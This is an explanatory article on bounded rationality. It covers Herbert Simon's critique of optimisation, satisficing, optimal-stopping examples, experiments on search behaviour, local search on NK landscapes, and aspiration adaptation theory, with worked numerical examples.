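# Bounded rationality and heuristic choice

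## What full optimisation demands and which limits prevent it

Bounded rationality is purposeful choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing power. The term also refers to the study of such choice by psychologists, economists, decision theorists and game theorists. The field began as a criticism of economists, who had long modelled people as optimisers. An optimiser compares all the available options by all their consequences and takes the best, a procedure called global optimisation. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics, thought that no living creature could choose that way except in very simple situations, and he set out to describe what people do instead.

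Global optimisation can be out of reach even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a driver has to visit 20 cities once each and return home by the shortest route, which is known as the travelling-salesman problem. From home there are 19 possible first stops, then 18 possible second stops, and so on, making 19! orders. Every route has the same length in both directions, so the number of different routes is 19!/2, about 6 × 10^16. A computer that measured a billion routes a second would need nearly two years to check them all. For 25 cities it would need about ten million years. Mathematicians have better methods than listing, and computers have used them to find provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, but no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time in the hardest cases. A driver with only a map and ten minutes cannot use these methods.

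The driver at least knows every distance and has a single goal. Most choices lack both comforts.

### The expected-utility rule

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a paper of 1955, broke the optimiser's task into its parts. There is a set of options. There is a set of outcomes, the states of affairs that might follow from choosing one option or another. A payoff is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome, and each option comes with a probability for each of its possible outcomes. The standard rule for combining these is to take the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability and added up:

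EU(option) = Σ probability(outcome, given the option) × payoff(outcome)

A woman with a stall at a summer fair must order her stock the day before, and can afford either ice cream or sandwiches. She puts the chance of sun at 0.6.

| Option | Payoff if sunny (0.6) | Payoff if rainy (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 100 | −40 | 60 − 16 = 44 |
| Sandwiches | 40 | 30 | 24 + 12 = 36 |

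The rule favours ice cream as long as the chance of sun is above about 54 per cent. The payoffs are utilities, which need not be proportional to money, because a loss that costs her the month's rent may matter more to her than a gain of the same size. Simon also described a more cautious rule, max-min, which uses no probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under that rule, she orders sandwiches.

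The usual justification for weighting utilities by probability and adding them, rather than combining them some other way, is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* concerns a person's preferences among prospects, which are lists of consequences with their probabilities, and it has three conditions. First, she can rank any two prospects or is indifferent between them, and her rankings never run in a circle. Second, if she ranks P above Q and Q above R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to her as Q. Third, if she prefers P to Q, she still does after someone mixes the same third prospect into both at the same odds. If she meets these conditions, there is some scale of utilities on which she always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. She need not do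 any sums or even know that the scale exists, which matters for the defence of the rule described below.

### Four demands and the limits that defeat them

The stallholder's table was supplied ready-made, but outside textbooks somebody has to fill it in, and Simon argued that nobody can do so for choices of any complexity. In his 1955 paper he based this claim on common experience, not experiments, and wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations, or could. He restated the demands of full optimisation in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), and the two lists together contain four demands.

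The optimiser first needs a full list of the options. People have to search for theirs, which takes time, and the options may not wait. Someone selling a house usually gets offers one by one and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A flat-hunter who has viewed forty flats may have lost the first few to other tenants and forgotten their details. Even when people are given a list, they look for options beyond it. Simon gave students and friends a problem about running a hot-dog stand, in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they could not compute. They were extremely reluctant to choose among the options allowed and kept trying to invent safer ones.

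The optimiser also needs to foresee every consequence of every option. Often the facts are missing, but chess, where both players see the whole board, shows that even full information is not enough. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, can unfold in about 10^24 legal ways. Human experts seldom consider as many as a hundred lines before moving, and the programs that now beat every grandmaster also examine only a small fraction of the possibilities, because both lack the computing power and time to examine them all. Expected-utility theory makes no allowance for these limits, since it requires a person to act on everything that follows logically from what she knows. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped to found the modern theory, pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully, even if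 the computation cost more than the prize (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Next, the payoffs must all be comparable on one scale. Simon's small example is a person weighing two jobs that differ in salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. She may know all four facts about both jobs and still have no rate at which to trade sunshine for prestige. His larger example came from a field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934–35, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the aims of the programme, and yet they quarrelled continually over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. An economics textbook would have told them to shift money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. They could not, because neither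 had any measure of the good that a dollar did. The public works man saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, and the recreation man saw it as a place where children played together with adults to guide them. More computing power would not have helped these two, and it is hard to see what missing fact would have settled the matter either. (Some payoffs are unknown for a humbler reason: as Simon remarked, one doesn't know how much one likes cheese until one has eaten some.)

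Finally, full optimisation requires knowing probabilities. Simon worked out the best policy for a house-seller who gets offers day by day. On any given day, the lowest price he should accept equals the price he can expect to get by waiting and choosing well from then on. To apply this policy, the seller must know how likely offers of every size are on every later day, and a person who sells two or three houses in a lifetime has no way to learn that.

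### Bounded rationality in Simon's sense

Simon proposed replacing full optimisation with a kind of rational behaviour "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms actually have. He had no name for it in 1955; Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, date the phrase "bounded rationality" to his 1957 book. He considered this behaviour rational because the choosers he had in mind pursue goals and think about how to reach them. Some economists used the word differently. Gary Becker, for example, counted any deviation from utility maximisation as irrational, and Simon noted that bounded rationality was therefore irrational in Becker's terms.

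Simon later compared rational behaviour to the cutting of a pair of scissors, whose two blades are the structure of the task environment and the person's computational capabilities. Explaining behaviour requires studying both. An adult who plays noughts and crosses perfectly cannot play chess perfectly with the same mind, and two people facing the same chess position may choose differently because they know different things about chess. Simon's 1955 paper dealt mostly with the mind, and his 1956 paper dealt with the environment.

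Simon sharpened the contrast with economics in a 1976 lecture, *From substantive to procedural rationality*. He called behaviour substantively rational when it suits the person's goals under the conditions she faces, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. The problem of finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals, with known foods at known prices, has a definite answer that a standard algorithm can compute. A substantive theory of rationality only has to characterise that answer, while a procedural theory is about the method of finding it. The distinction matters for the 20-city route because a shortest route certainly exists, but telling the driver to take it doesn't help him, and he needs an efficient way to find a good one.

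If people are substantively rational, an economist who knows their goals and circumstances can deduce what they will do by reasoning alone. If they are only procedurally rational, the economist also has to find out what they know, how they picture the problem and what methods they have learned. Simon (1986), in *Rationality in Psychology and Economics*, therefore insisted on distinguishing the real world from the actor's perception of it.

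The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes describing how people choose from advising them how to choose, and both from setting the standard for judging a choice. In the driver's case, a description reports the route he drives, good advice takes account of his map and his ten minutes, and the standard is the length of the route. Nobody disputes that shorter is better there, but people do dispute whether expected utility is the right standard, and therefore whether someone who departs from it has made an error.

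Much of the research on bounded rationality concerns heuristics, which are simple procedures that ignore some of the information. A heuristic has a search rule for what to look at and in what order, a stopping rule for when to quit looking, and a decision rule for choosing from what has been found. One heuristic for the driver is always to go next to the nearest city he has not yet visited. He searches by reading the distance to each remaining city, stops when he has looked at each of them once, and chooses the nearest. Over the whole trip he reads 190 distances, whereas the full list contains 6 × 10^16 routes. Because he never looks beyond the next leg, he may leave some far-off city to the end and have to drive a long way back for it. Simon's best-known heuristic, satisficing, or taking the first option found that is good enough, has the same three parts.

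### The "as if" defence

Most economists of Simon's day would have agreed that people do not calculate expected utilities in their heads, but would have said that this didn't matter. Milton Friedman made the classic case for this position in 1953, arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and that the realism of its assumptions is no separate test. An expert billiard player does not solve equations of motion, but supposing that he plays as if he did predicts his shots very well, because he would not be an expert unless he got much the same results. Firms, Friedman argued, likewise behave as if they maximised profits, since those that stray far from doing so tend to go out of business. One critic, writing at Evonomics, recalls being dumbfounded by the billiard example in 1967, and another, at Mises Wire, lists it among methodological errors.

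Simon rejected Friedman's position, which he called the "principle of unreality" in *Testability and Approximation*, a short essay for the 1962 meetings of the American Economic Association. In his Nobel lecture, he pointed out that economists might have to settle for testing a theory by its predictions about whole markets if nobody could observe people deciding. But psychologists can observe decisions second by second, and a theory that contradicts those observations is at least partly wrong.

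He also argued that the market evidence did not favour maximisation. People generally buy less of a thing when its price rises, but Becker himself had shown that this follows under many decision rules, some of them quite irrational. Suppose shoppers pick at random among the baskets they can afford. When coffee becomes more expensive, they can no longer afford the baskets with the most coffee, so on average they buy less of it, even though none of them is maximising.

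The most damaging reply is that people often fail to behave even as if they had done the calculation. Simon cited studies by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues of who buys flood insurance, where the choices departed widely from expected utility. A simpler case is in his 1976 lecture. Experimenters show a person a random sequence of two symbols, one of which comes up 70 per cent of the time, and pay for each correct guess of the next symbol. Always guessing the common symbol is right 70 per cent of the time. Almost nobody does it. People look for a pattern and end up guessing each symbol about as often as it appears, which makes them right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. (The only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists at the RAND Corporation.)

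Friedman's hypothesis probably still predicts the billiard player's shots well, but he has played thousands of them and seen at once where each ball went. A householder deciding about flood insurance may see one flood in a lifetime, so there is little reason to expect her to reach the optimum by practice. The "as if" assumption therefore needs checking case by case. Simon compared it to the law of falling bodies in a vacuum, which is an excellent approximation for many purposes but does not predict how fast a heavy object sinks in molasses.

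### When the outcome depends on other people

Some choices are harder still, because the outcome depends on what other people choose. In a game, several players each choose a strategy, and each player's payoff depends on the strategies of all. In the nineteenth century, the French economist Cournot studied one such case, a market with only a few sellers. Suppose two firms sell spring water that costs nothing to produce, and the price is 12 minus the total number of barrels they bring to market. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what she expects the others to do. If one firm expects the other to bring 6 barrels, its best response is 3, for a profit of 3 × 3 = 9; if it expects 4, its best response is 4, for a profit of 16. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response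 to the others', which here means 4 barrels each. To reach it by reasoning, each firm has to forecast the other correctly while the other is trying to forecast it, which Simon called the "outguessing" problem. He thought game theory had mainly shown that no unambiguous standard of rationality exists for such situations. Some games have several Nash equilibria, and a player who has computed all of them must still guess which one the others expect.

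## Satisficing: stopping at the first good-enough option

Someone selling a house without knowing what later buyers will offer can set a minimum price and accept the first offer that meets it. Simon based his alternative to expected utility on decisions like this. He described the procedure in a 1955 paper and called it "satisficing" in a 1956 sequel.

### The 1955 procedure

Simon's first simplification was to replace the utility of each outcome with one of two values, 1 if the outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. His house-seller counts any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and any price below it as unsatisfactory. That price is her aspiration level, an idea Simon took from psychologists such as Kurt Lewin.

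The chooser then picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes and looks for an option that can lead only to outcomes in that set. Suppose the stallholder at the summer fair needs a payoff of at least 25 to cover the fee for her pitch. In her table of payoffs, ice cream gives 100 in the sun but −40 in the rain, so it fails. Sandwiches give 40 or 30, so they pass, and she orders them without estimating the chance of sun. If she looks at the options one at a time, as people usually do, she can stop there and ignore whatever else the wholesaler sells.

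Satisficing greatly reduces the information a chooser needs. Simon's chooser starts with only a rough idea of where each option leads and investigates further only where a satisfactory outcome seems possible. Once she finds a satisfactory option, more information can't improve her choice, because that option already scores 1, the highest value on her scale.

Simon himself raised an objection to rating outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A house seller may find both $16,000 and $25,000 very satisfactory, but anybody would rather have $25,000. He answered that the seller rarely has both offers at once. He also suggested that two values may be a fair approximation when gains beyond some point add little to a person's utility. The first answer suits a house sale, but the second hardly does, because the $9,000 difference was a great deal of money in 1955.

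When several options would pass, she takes the first of them she examines, just as a chess player who finds a forced mate plays it and does not look for another. When none would pass, she is stuck. Had the stallholder needed 50, both of her options would have failed. Simon's remedy was to let the aspiration level rise when a person finds satisfactory options easily and fall when she finds them hard to come by, so that after enough failures some option will pass. In an example from Giarlotta and Petralia, a house-seller who hears only low bids becomes discouraged and reduces her price. She could also keep her standard and look for more options, and Simon expected persistent people to lean that way. He admitted that all this was vague. He did not say how fast aspirations should move, though he suspected that they rise and fall differently. Someone who wants several things at once, such as salary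 and a good climate, can have an aspiration level for each.

### Looking for a good move in chess

Simon thought that chess players choose many of their moves this way. White pictures some positions, perhaps ten moves ahead, that are clearly won for him, and picks a move that would lead to one of them if Black answered as White hopes. Then he goes through Black's other answers. If they all lead to positions he also recognises as won, he plays the move. If Black has an escape, White drops the move and tries another. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions and found that he had to examine fewer than 100 of the 10^24 or so possible lines.

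The saving is so large because the player only has to notice when a won position has turned into a drawn or lost one, and does not have to rank positions. The method therefore depends on the player recognizing a fair number of the won positions as won.

Two chess positions that Simon analysed himself are thin evidence. They were probably also favourable cases, because Simon called them "chess combinations" in his 1953 draft of the paper. These are sequences in which one side's threats leave the other with few sensible replies. But later work supported the general picture. In his 1976 lecture, Simon reviewed research on expert players by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot and by his own laboratory. The experts formed an aspiration for the position, revised it as they analysed, and stopped searching when they found a good enough move.

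### Selling a house in five days

In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out where a fully informed house-seller would put her dividing line. Each day she sets an acceptance price, takes the best offer above it, and otherwise keeps the house until the next day. The best acceptance price for any day equals what she can expect from waiting, so each day's price depends on the next day's. If there is a last day on which she will certainly sell, she can start there and work backwards.

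Suppose that one offer arrives on each of five days, that every amount between 0 and 100 is equally likely, and that she must take the fifth offer whatever it is. If she refuses on day four, she gets the fifth offer, which is worth 50 on average, so on day four she should accept anything above 50. If she refuses on day three, she meets the fourth offer with a threshold of 50. Half the time the offer beats that threshold, and then it averages 75. The other half of the time she refuses it and expects 50. Refusing on day three is therefore worth 62.5, and that is her threshold for the day. In general, when the next day's threshold is d, refusing today is worth

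50 + d²/200

which makes her thresholds about 70 on day two and 74 on day one. One more step gives the average proceeds of the whole policy, 77.5.

Now let her use a single threshold t, written as a fraction of 100, on all of the first four days. She sells on one of them with probability 1 − t⁴, for (1 + t)/2 on average, and otherwise takes the last offer, worth 1/2 on average. Her expected proceeds, again as a fraction of 100, are

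(1 − t⁴)(1 + t)/2 + t⁴/2 = (1 + t − t⁵)/2

This is highest when 5t⁴ = 1, which puts t at about 0.67.

| Seller's policy | Average proceeds |
|---|---|
| Take the first offer | 50 |
| Fixed threshold of 30 | 64.9 |
| Fixed threshold of 50 | 73.4 |
| Fixed threshold of 67 | 76.7 |
| Fixed threshold of 80 | 73.6 |
| Fixed threshold of 90 | 65.5 |
| Threshold of 80, lowered by 10 a day, last offer accepted | 77.3 |
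| Optimal thresholds (74, 70, 62.5, 50, 0) | 77.5 |

With the best single threshold, the seller gets about 1 per cent less than the optimiser, and any threshold between 50 and 80 brings in more than 73. A threshold that is too low or too high, such as 30 or 90, costs her about 15 per cent. At 30 she usually sells on the first day, often to a poor bidder. At 90 she refuses all of the first four offers about two times in three and then has to take whatever comes.

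A threshold of 67 works well only because offers range from 0 to 100, and a seller who knew that could also calculate the optimal thresholds. Suppose she has misjudged the market and no buyer will offer more than 70. The fixed threshold of 67 then earns her 40 on average, compared with 54 for the best policy in that market. A threshold that starts at 80 and falls by 10 a day recovers part of the difference, earning 45 on average.

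Simon's advice to the uninformed seller was similar. She assumes there is some price at which she could certainly sell in the end. She sets her first acceptance price quite high, watches what buyers offer, and moves that price up or down until she gets an offer she accepts, without ever calculating a probability. Simon called this a "more bumbling kind of rationality" and thought people could manage it in a wide range of practical situations.

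### A forager that cannot plan

The sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), examined how simple an organism's method of choosing could be in a favorable environment. Simon imagined a creature whose only need is food, which lies in heaps at random points of a branching network. The creature can see a few moves ahead. It wanders until it sees food, goes straight to it, eats, and then stops looking for food until it is hungry again.

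Its chance of survival depends on four quantities: the proportion p of points that have food, the number d of paths leading on from each point, the number v of moves ahead that it can see, and the number H of moves that it can make between meals without starving. Each move brings d^v new points into view at the edge of its vision, and the chance that none of them has food is (1 − p)^(d^v). It can afford H − v moves of wandering, because it needs the last v to reach the food it has seen. Its probability of finding the next meal in time is therefore

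P = 1 − (1 − p)^((H − v)·d^v)

Simon later gave the creature a human form in Hugo, the hero of *a short story by herbert simon* (posted online in 2020). Hugo lives in a maze of rooms, each with four or five glass doors, and can see through five or six doors in a row. When he is hungry, he looks through each door for a dining table, and if he sees none, he walks into another room and looks again. Suppose four doors lead on from every room, one room in 10,000 has a table, and Hugo can pass through 100 rooms before he starves. If he sees five rooms ahead, he looks into 1,024 new rooms with each move and starves before his next meal about once in 17,000 searches. The risk is about 9 per cent if he sees four rooms ahead and 54 per cent if he sees three.

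Eyesight matters this much because v is an exponent in the formula. *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* also inspired a computer model, *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, in which vision and fairly direct movement are likewise important where resources are rare. With the longest sight in the example, Hugo typically spots a table after about ten rooms and has enough energy for a hundred. Planning the shortest route to the nearest table would save him some walking but would hardly change his chance of survival.

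Simon extended the argument to animals with several needs. As long as meeting each need leaves time to spare, the animal can attend to whichever is pressing, without a common scale for trading food against water. Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017) quotes his statement that the animal needs only a path allowing "satisfaction at some specified level of all of its needs".

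The formula assumes that nobody else is eating the food. Simon still thought his argument fitted evolution. In a remark from his autobiography, quoted in Collins's *Simon's Models of My Life* (2012), he wrote that natural selection predicts only that survivors will be "fit enough, that is, fitter than their losing competitors". Being fitter than competitors is a much stricter standard than "fit enough" suggests, because rivals can raise the level that counts as enough. In a crowded maze, Hugo might therefore have to plan his routes.

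### Watching people search

A person's final choice does not show whether she satisficed, because she may have stopped early or looked at everything and taken what she thought best. To tell, an observer has to follow her search. According to *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017), a satisficer should take the last option she looked at, unless she has looked at them all, and the value of the best option she has seen so far should predict whether she keeps looking.

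*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) tracked how students at New York University searched for the best option in a list. The students chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts, each written out in words as a chain of three or seven additions and subtractions, so finding the largest took work. In a first experiment, 22 students took as long as they liked and received the amounts they had chosen in two rounds drawn at random. They missed the best amount in 38 per cent of rounds and fell short of it by an average of $3.12 a round. On lists of 40 amounts with seven operations each, they missed it 65 per cent of the time.

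In the second experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time during two minutes. The computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards, so it was in their interest to keep the best amount they had found so far selected. For almost 70 per cent of the students, more than nine in ten switches were to a larger amount. Students also tended to keep searching until they held an amount above a certain level, then stop. Caplin and colleagues estimated one such level for each type of list. The rule of stopping above that level matched between 78 and 90 per cent of the students' decisions to stop or go on, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

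They tested two other explanations. One was that students searched for a fixed time, but those who hit on a high amount first stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took much longer. The other was that students examined every option but got the sums wrong. A model built on that assumption needed very large errors, and it still predicted better results on the long, hard lists than the students achieved. A handful of students, however, followed the threshold rule less than half the time.

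Because a satisficer stops early, her choice can depend on the order in which she looks at the options. About half of the students worked down the screen from the top, and they were less likely to find the best amount when it was near the bottom. In the marketing paper *A Satisficing Choice Model*, a shopper's choice also depends on the order in which she evaluates the products, so the experiment recorded what people looked at as well as what they chose. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose among different numbers of options under time pressure. People chose well among the items they had seen, but they looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices. They stopped searching in a way that had features of both satisficing and optimal search.

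Simon also expected aspirations to fall when search goes badly, and there is evidence that thresholds do fall. In the usual economic model of job search, the lowest wage a person will accept stays the same for as long as she looks, but data from real labour markets suggest that it declines. In *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011) had people search in real time in a laboratory where the prospects never got worse, so a constant threshold would have paid best. Their subjects still lowered their thresholds sharply. Brown and colleagues attributed this to searching becoming more burdensome the longer it went on, rather than to the discouragement Simon had in mind.

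When the number of offers is limited, as in the five-day house sale, the threshold should fall over time. Baumann, Singmann, Gershman and colleagues (2020), in *A linear threshold model for optimal stopping behavior*, studied people who saw options one at a time and could not go back to any they had refused. A threshold that moved by the same amount at every step described their choices better than earlier models did. People who use this linear rule instead of the optimal curve need not lose much. The seller who starts at 80 and lowers her threshold by 10 a day ends up 0.2 short of the optimum.

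Some searchers do without a threshold. In a 1982 experiment on people shopping for a low price, the British economist John Hey described several rules of thumb, including the one-bounce rule, under which a shopper gets at least two quotations and stops as soon as a price is higher than the one before it. The rule requires no knowledge of the market, but it takes no account of how good the prices are. The shopper has to get a second quotation even if the first was a bargain, and she has to keep asking as long as prices fall, even if they are all exorbitant.

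### The objection that satisficing is optimal search in disguise

In 1961 the economist George Stigler published a theory of search in which, for example, the buyer of a second-hand car keeps searching until the expected gain from one more inquiry no longer covers its cost. On this view an aspiration level is nothing new, since an optimiser would also use a threshold when searching is costly. *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (Callebaut, 2007) discusses a version of this argument that its critic Jonathan Bendor called the "hallway syllogism". According to the syllogism, bounded rationality boils down to satisficing, satisficing is a theory of search that counts the costs of computation, and bounded rationality is therefore "just a minor tweak" on optimal search theory. Callebaut and Bendor both reject this argument.

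Simon accepted the mathematics, having worked through the house sale himself. He wrote in 1955 that it would make sense to speak of the best degree of persistence if a person could measure payoffs and the cost of finding options in the same units, but that "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs". To find the optimal stopping point, the car buyer would have to estimate the costs and benefits of further search, in a situation already too complicated for her to optimise. She can instead form an aspiration from what she has seen so far. In his Nobel lecture, Simon conceded that aspirations that kept adapting might in the long run settle where optimal search would put them, but he argued that people could get there without doing the optimiser's calculation.

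The two accounts do make different predictions when something changes that ought not to matter to an optimiser. Caplin and colleagues worked out the optimal threshold for their first experiment, in which the students had no time limit. It is the level u at which

average of (value − u, counted as 0 when negative) = cost of examining one more option

This equation does not include the length of the list, but the students' thresholds rose with it, from about $10 on lists of ten three-step sums to more than $16 on lists of forty. The amounts came from the same distribution for both lengths. For someone who values every dollar equally, both thresholds could be optimal only if working out one sum cost about 32 cents on the short list and 6 cents on the long one, although the sums on the long list were no easier. A more natural explanation is that people expect to find something better in a longer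 list and set their aspirations higher.

In the second experiment, an optimiser would also have lowered her threshold during the two minutes, because the later she found a better option, the less likely it was to count. Caplin and colleagues found no such decline. They suggest that the students may have used a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, as Simon had proposed, instead of adjusting their search finely to each one. The students did respond to some incentives. They accepted lower amounts when the sums were longer. Their thresholds were also lower in the second experiment, where further search was worth less, for four of the six types of list, though the difference was statistically significant for only two.

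## Local search: improving the current choice step by step

A person with an aspiration level knows when to stop looking, but she still has to decide where to look next. Often she looks at options close to her current choice. Local search means making small changes to that choice and keeping the ones that improve it. The driver with 20 cities can use it once he has any route, such as the one from the nearest-city heuristic. He swaps two cities in the order, keeps the new route if it is shorter, and continues until no swap shortens the route. He has at most 190 swaps to check in each round.

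The neighbours of a searcher's current choice are the choices they can reach with one small change. The searcher decides what counts as small. For a tour of cities, Kauffman and Levin (1987) point out in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* that exchanging four cities at a time would give each route different neighbours without changing the set of routes. Moving repeatedly to a better neighbour is called hill climbing. It ends at a local optimum, a choice better than all its neighbours, but may never reach the global optimum, the best choice of all.

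Suppose a café owner must decide whether to open for breakfast, whether to buy a bread oven, and whether to hire an assistant. In the table, the first digit is 1 if she opens for breakfast, the second is 1 if she buys the oven, and the third is 1 if she hires the assistant.

| Choice | Payoff | Neighbours with a higher payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 000 (none of the three) | 5 | none |
| 100 (breakfast) | 4 | 000, 110 |
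| 010 (oven) | 3 | 000, 011, 110 |
| 001 (assistant) | 4 | 000, 011 |
| 110 (breakfast and oven) | 6 | 111 |
| 101 (breakfast and assistant) | 3 | 001, 100, 111 |
| 011 (oven and assistant) | 6 | 111 |
| 111 (all three) | 10 | none |

If she starts at 000, making any one change alone makes her worse off. Without fresh bread, few people come to breakfast, the oven costs more than it earns, and the assistant has nothing to do. She therefore stays at 000, with a payoff of 5, although making all three changes together would double it.

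If she had started anywhere else, she would have reached 111 by always moving to her best neighbour. A climber who takes any improvement she finds is less likely to get there. From 100, for example, she may close for breakfast again, which raises her payoff from 4 to 5 but leaves her stuck at 000. From a random starting point, such a climber ends at 000 one time in three.

American carmakers seem to have met this problem when they tried to copy their Japanese competitors' lean production methods. Janjic (2019) recounts in *Studying Search in Structures*, a master's thesis that reviews the research on search, that the carmakers first made isolated changes, such as buying flexible machinery, and gained little. Only companies that also changed their training, inventories and dealings with suppliers benefited from the methods.

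### The NK model

The café owner is stuck because the value of each decision depends on the other two. Stuart Kauffman built a model of evolution in which a researcher can adjust this interdependence. The "decisions" in his model are the sites of a protein or the genes of an organism. Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, applied it to how antibodies improve during an immune response.

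The model has N decisions, each with two settings, and each decision makes a contribution to the payoff that depends on its own setting and on the settings of K others. There are 2^(K+1) combinations of those settings, and for each one the modeller draws the contribution at random between 0 and 1. The payoff is the average:

payoff = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

In one of Kauffman and Weinberger's examples, N is 3 and K is 2, so every decision affects every contribution. Choice 100 has contributions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, for a payoff of 0.83. Switching only the second decision gives 110, whose contributions are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, for a payoff of 0.63. The landscape's two peaks are 100 and 111, which has a lower payoff of 0.70.

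With K = 0 there is only one peak. Each decision has a better setting regardless of the others, so a climber can fix the decisions one by one in any order and reach the global optimum. From a random start she needs N/2 steps on average, because about half of her decisions are already right.

With K = N − 1, any change redraws all the contributions, so a choice and its N neighbours have N + 1 unrelated payoffs. Each of these is equally likely to be the highest, which gives any choice a 1/(N + 1) chance of being a local optimum. There are 2^N choices, and the expected number of peaks is therefore

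2^N / (N + 1)

For ten decisions this is 1,024/11, or about 93. Between these extremes Kauffman and Weinberger used simulations. With 16 decisions they counted an average of 26 peaks at K = 2, 184 at K = 4 and 1,109 at K = 8. At K = 15 they counted 4,370, somewhat more than the 3,855 the formula predicts, and could not explain the difference.

Interdependence among decisions creates more local peaks, so climbers stop sooner. In simulations with 96 decisions, they stopped after about five steps when each decision depended on all the others, compared with 49 when the decisions were independent (K = 0). They also ended with a lower average payoff of 0.58, not far above the 0.5 that a random choice would give. A little interdependence helped, however. When each decision depended on two others (K = 2), the average payoff was 0.71, compared with 0.66 at K = 0, because interdependence made higher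 payoffs possible and the climbers could still find many of them.

*Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) applied the idea to firms. If a firm's attributes interact, its form at founding has a lasting effect, because its starting position influences which peak it finds. Two firms in the same market can therefore remain permanently different even if both keep improving.

### Small steps in policy

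The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that public officials search locally and are usually right to do so. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), he imagined an administrator in charge of inflation policy. The administrator could list everything society values, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth how much of another. He could then compare every possible policy, from central control of all prices to the removal of all public controls. Lindblom called this the root method and thought it impossible for complex problems. Under the branch method, the administrator aims to keep prices level, bears a few other goals in mind and ignores the rest. He compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one and expects to come back to the problem later.

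Officials know a good deal about the effects of small steps because they have taken similar ones before, and they can reverse a mistake quickly. Travelwest's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)* gives the example of urban traffic control, where an official knows the whole sequence of past measures and an outsider doesn't, so they may find each other's arguments unsatisfactory even when both make sense.

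Lindblom conceded that the branch method may miss excellent policies because no chain of past steps points to them. The café owner's 111 is an example. In a 1979 follow-up, he argued that a quick succession of small changes can alter more than an occasional large one. That is true when the small changes are improvements, or when someone is willing to accept bad ones along the way, but it does not help an official when every available small step makes things worse.

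### Moving several aspirations at once

Lindblom's administrator has several goals and no rate of exchange between them. Reinhard Selten, a German economist who shared the 1994 Nobel Prize, had a precise procedure for this situation. He and Heinz Sauermann published it in German in 1962, and Selten (1996), in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, set it out in English, in a paper that reached a journal in 1998. The chooser has a list, or vector, of goals, each with its own aspiration level, and she moves these levels up and down in fixed steps. She also needs an order of urgency, which settles the goal she would most like to raise next, and a retreat goal, which she lowers first when she has to give something up. There are three rules:

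1. If no option meets all the levels, lower the retreat goal by one step.
2. If some option meets them all, raise the most urgent goal that can go up a step with some option still meeting every level.
3. If no goal can go up, stop and take an option that meets the levels.

Suppose the café owner is comparing three plans for next year. Profit is her most urgent goal, then free days, then her cash reserve, which is also her retreat goal.

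| Plan | Profit (thousands) | Free days a week | Cash reserve (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 2 | 5 |

She first hopes for a profit of 30, one free day and a reserve of 15. No plan offers that, so she lowers her reserve target to 10, which both A and B meet. She then raises her profit target to 40, which leaves only B. She cannot raise the targets for profit to 50, free days to 2 or the reserve to 15 without ruling out every plan, so she stops and takes B. If free days had been more urgent to her than profit, she would have chosen A. She never had to say how much money a free day is worth.

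She never considers C, although it would give her 20 more in profit and one more free day than B, with 5 less in reserve. She lowers a goal only when no option meets her current levels, and once she had lowered the required reserve to 10, B met them. The procedure is thus a local search among aspirations, and like any local search, it can stop at a local optimum.

In a laboratory test of the theory, people changed their aspiration levels largely as these rules prescribe. Many settled on levels that they then hardly changed, and these people did better than the others. But some who had settled broke the rules to look for more profitable levels to settle on, as someone who suspected that a plan like C existed might do.

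### How people search a rugged landscape

Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014), in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, had people search NK landscapes in a laboratory. According to Janjic's description, participants made art for aliens by combining ten symbols, with 1,024 possible combinations. The task used aliens so that participants could not draw on knowledge of what sells. After each of 25 rounds, they learned what their latest combination had earned. The experimenters varied K and measured how far each combination was from the previous one.

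People searched adaptively, staying close to their current combination after a success and gradually moving further away after failures. Complexity affected this behaviour only through feedback, because people on more rugged landscapes had different runs of success and failure. Payoffs rose over the rounds, but by less and less.

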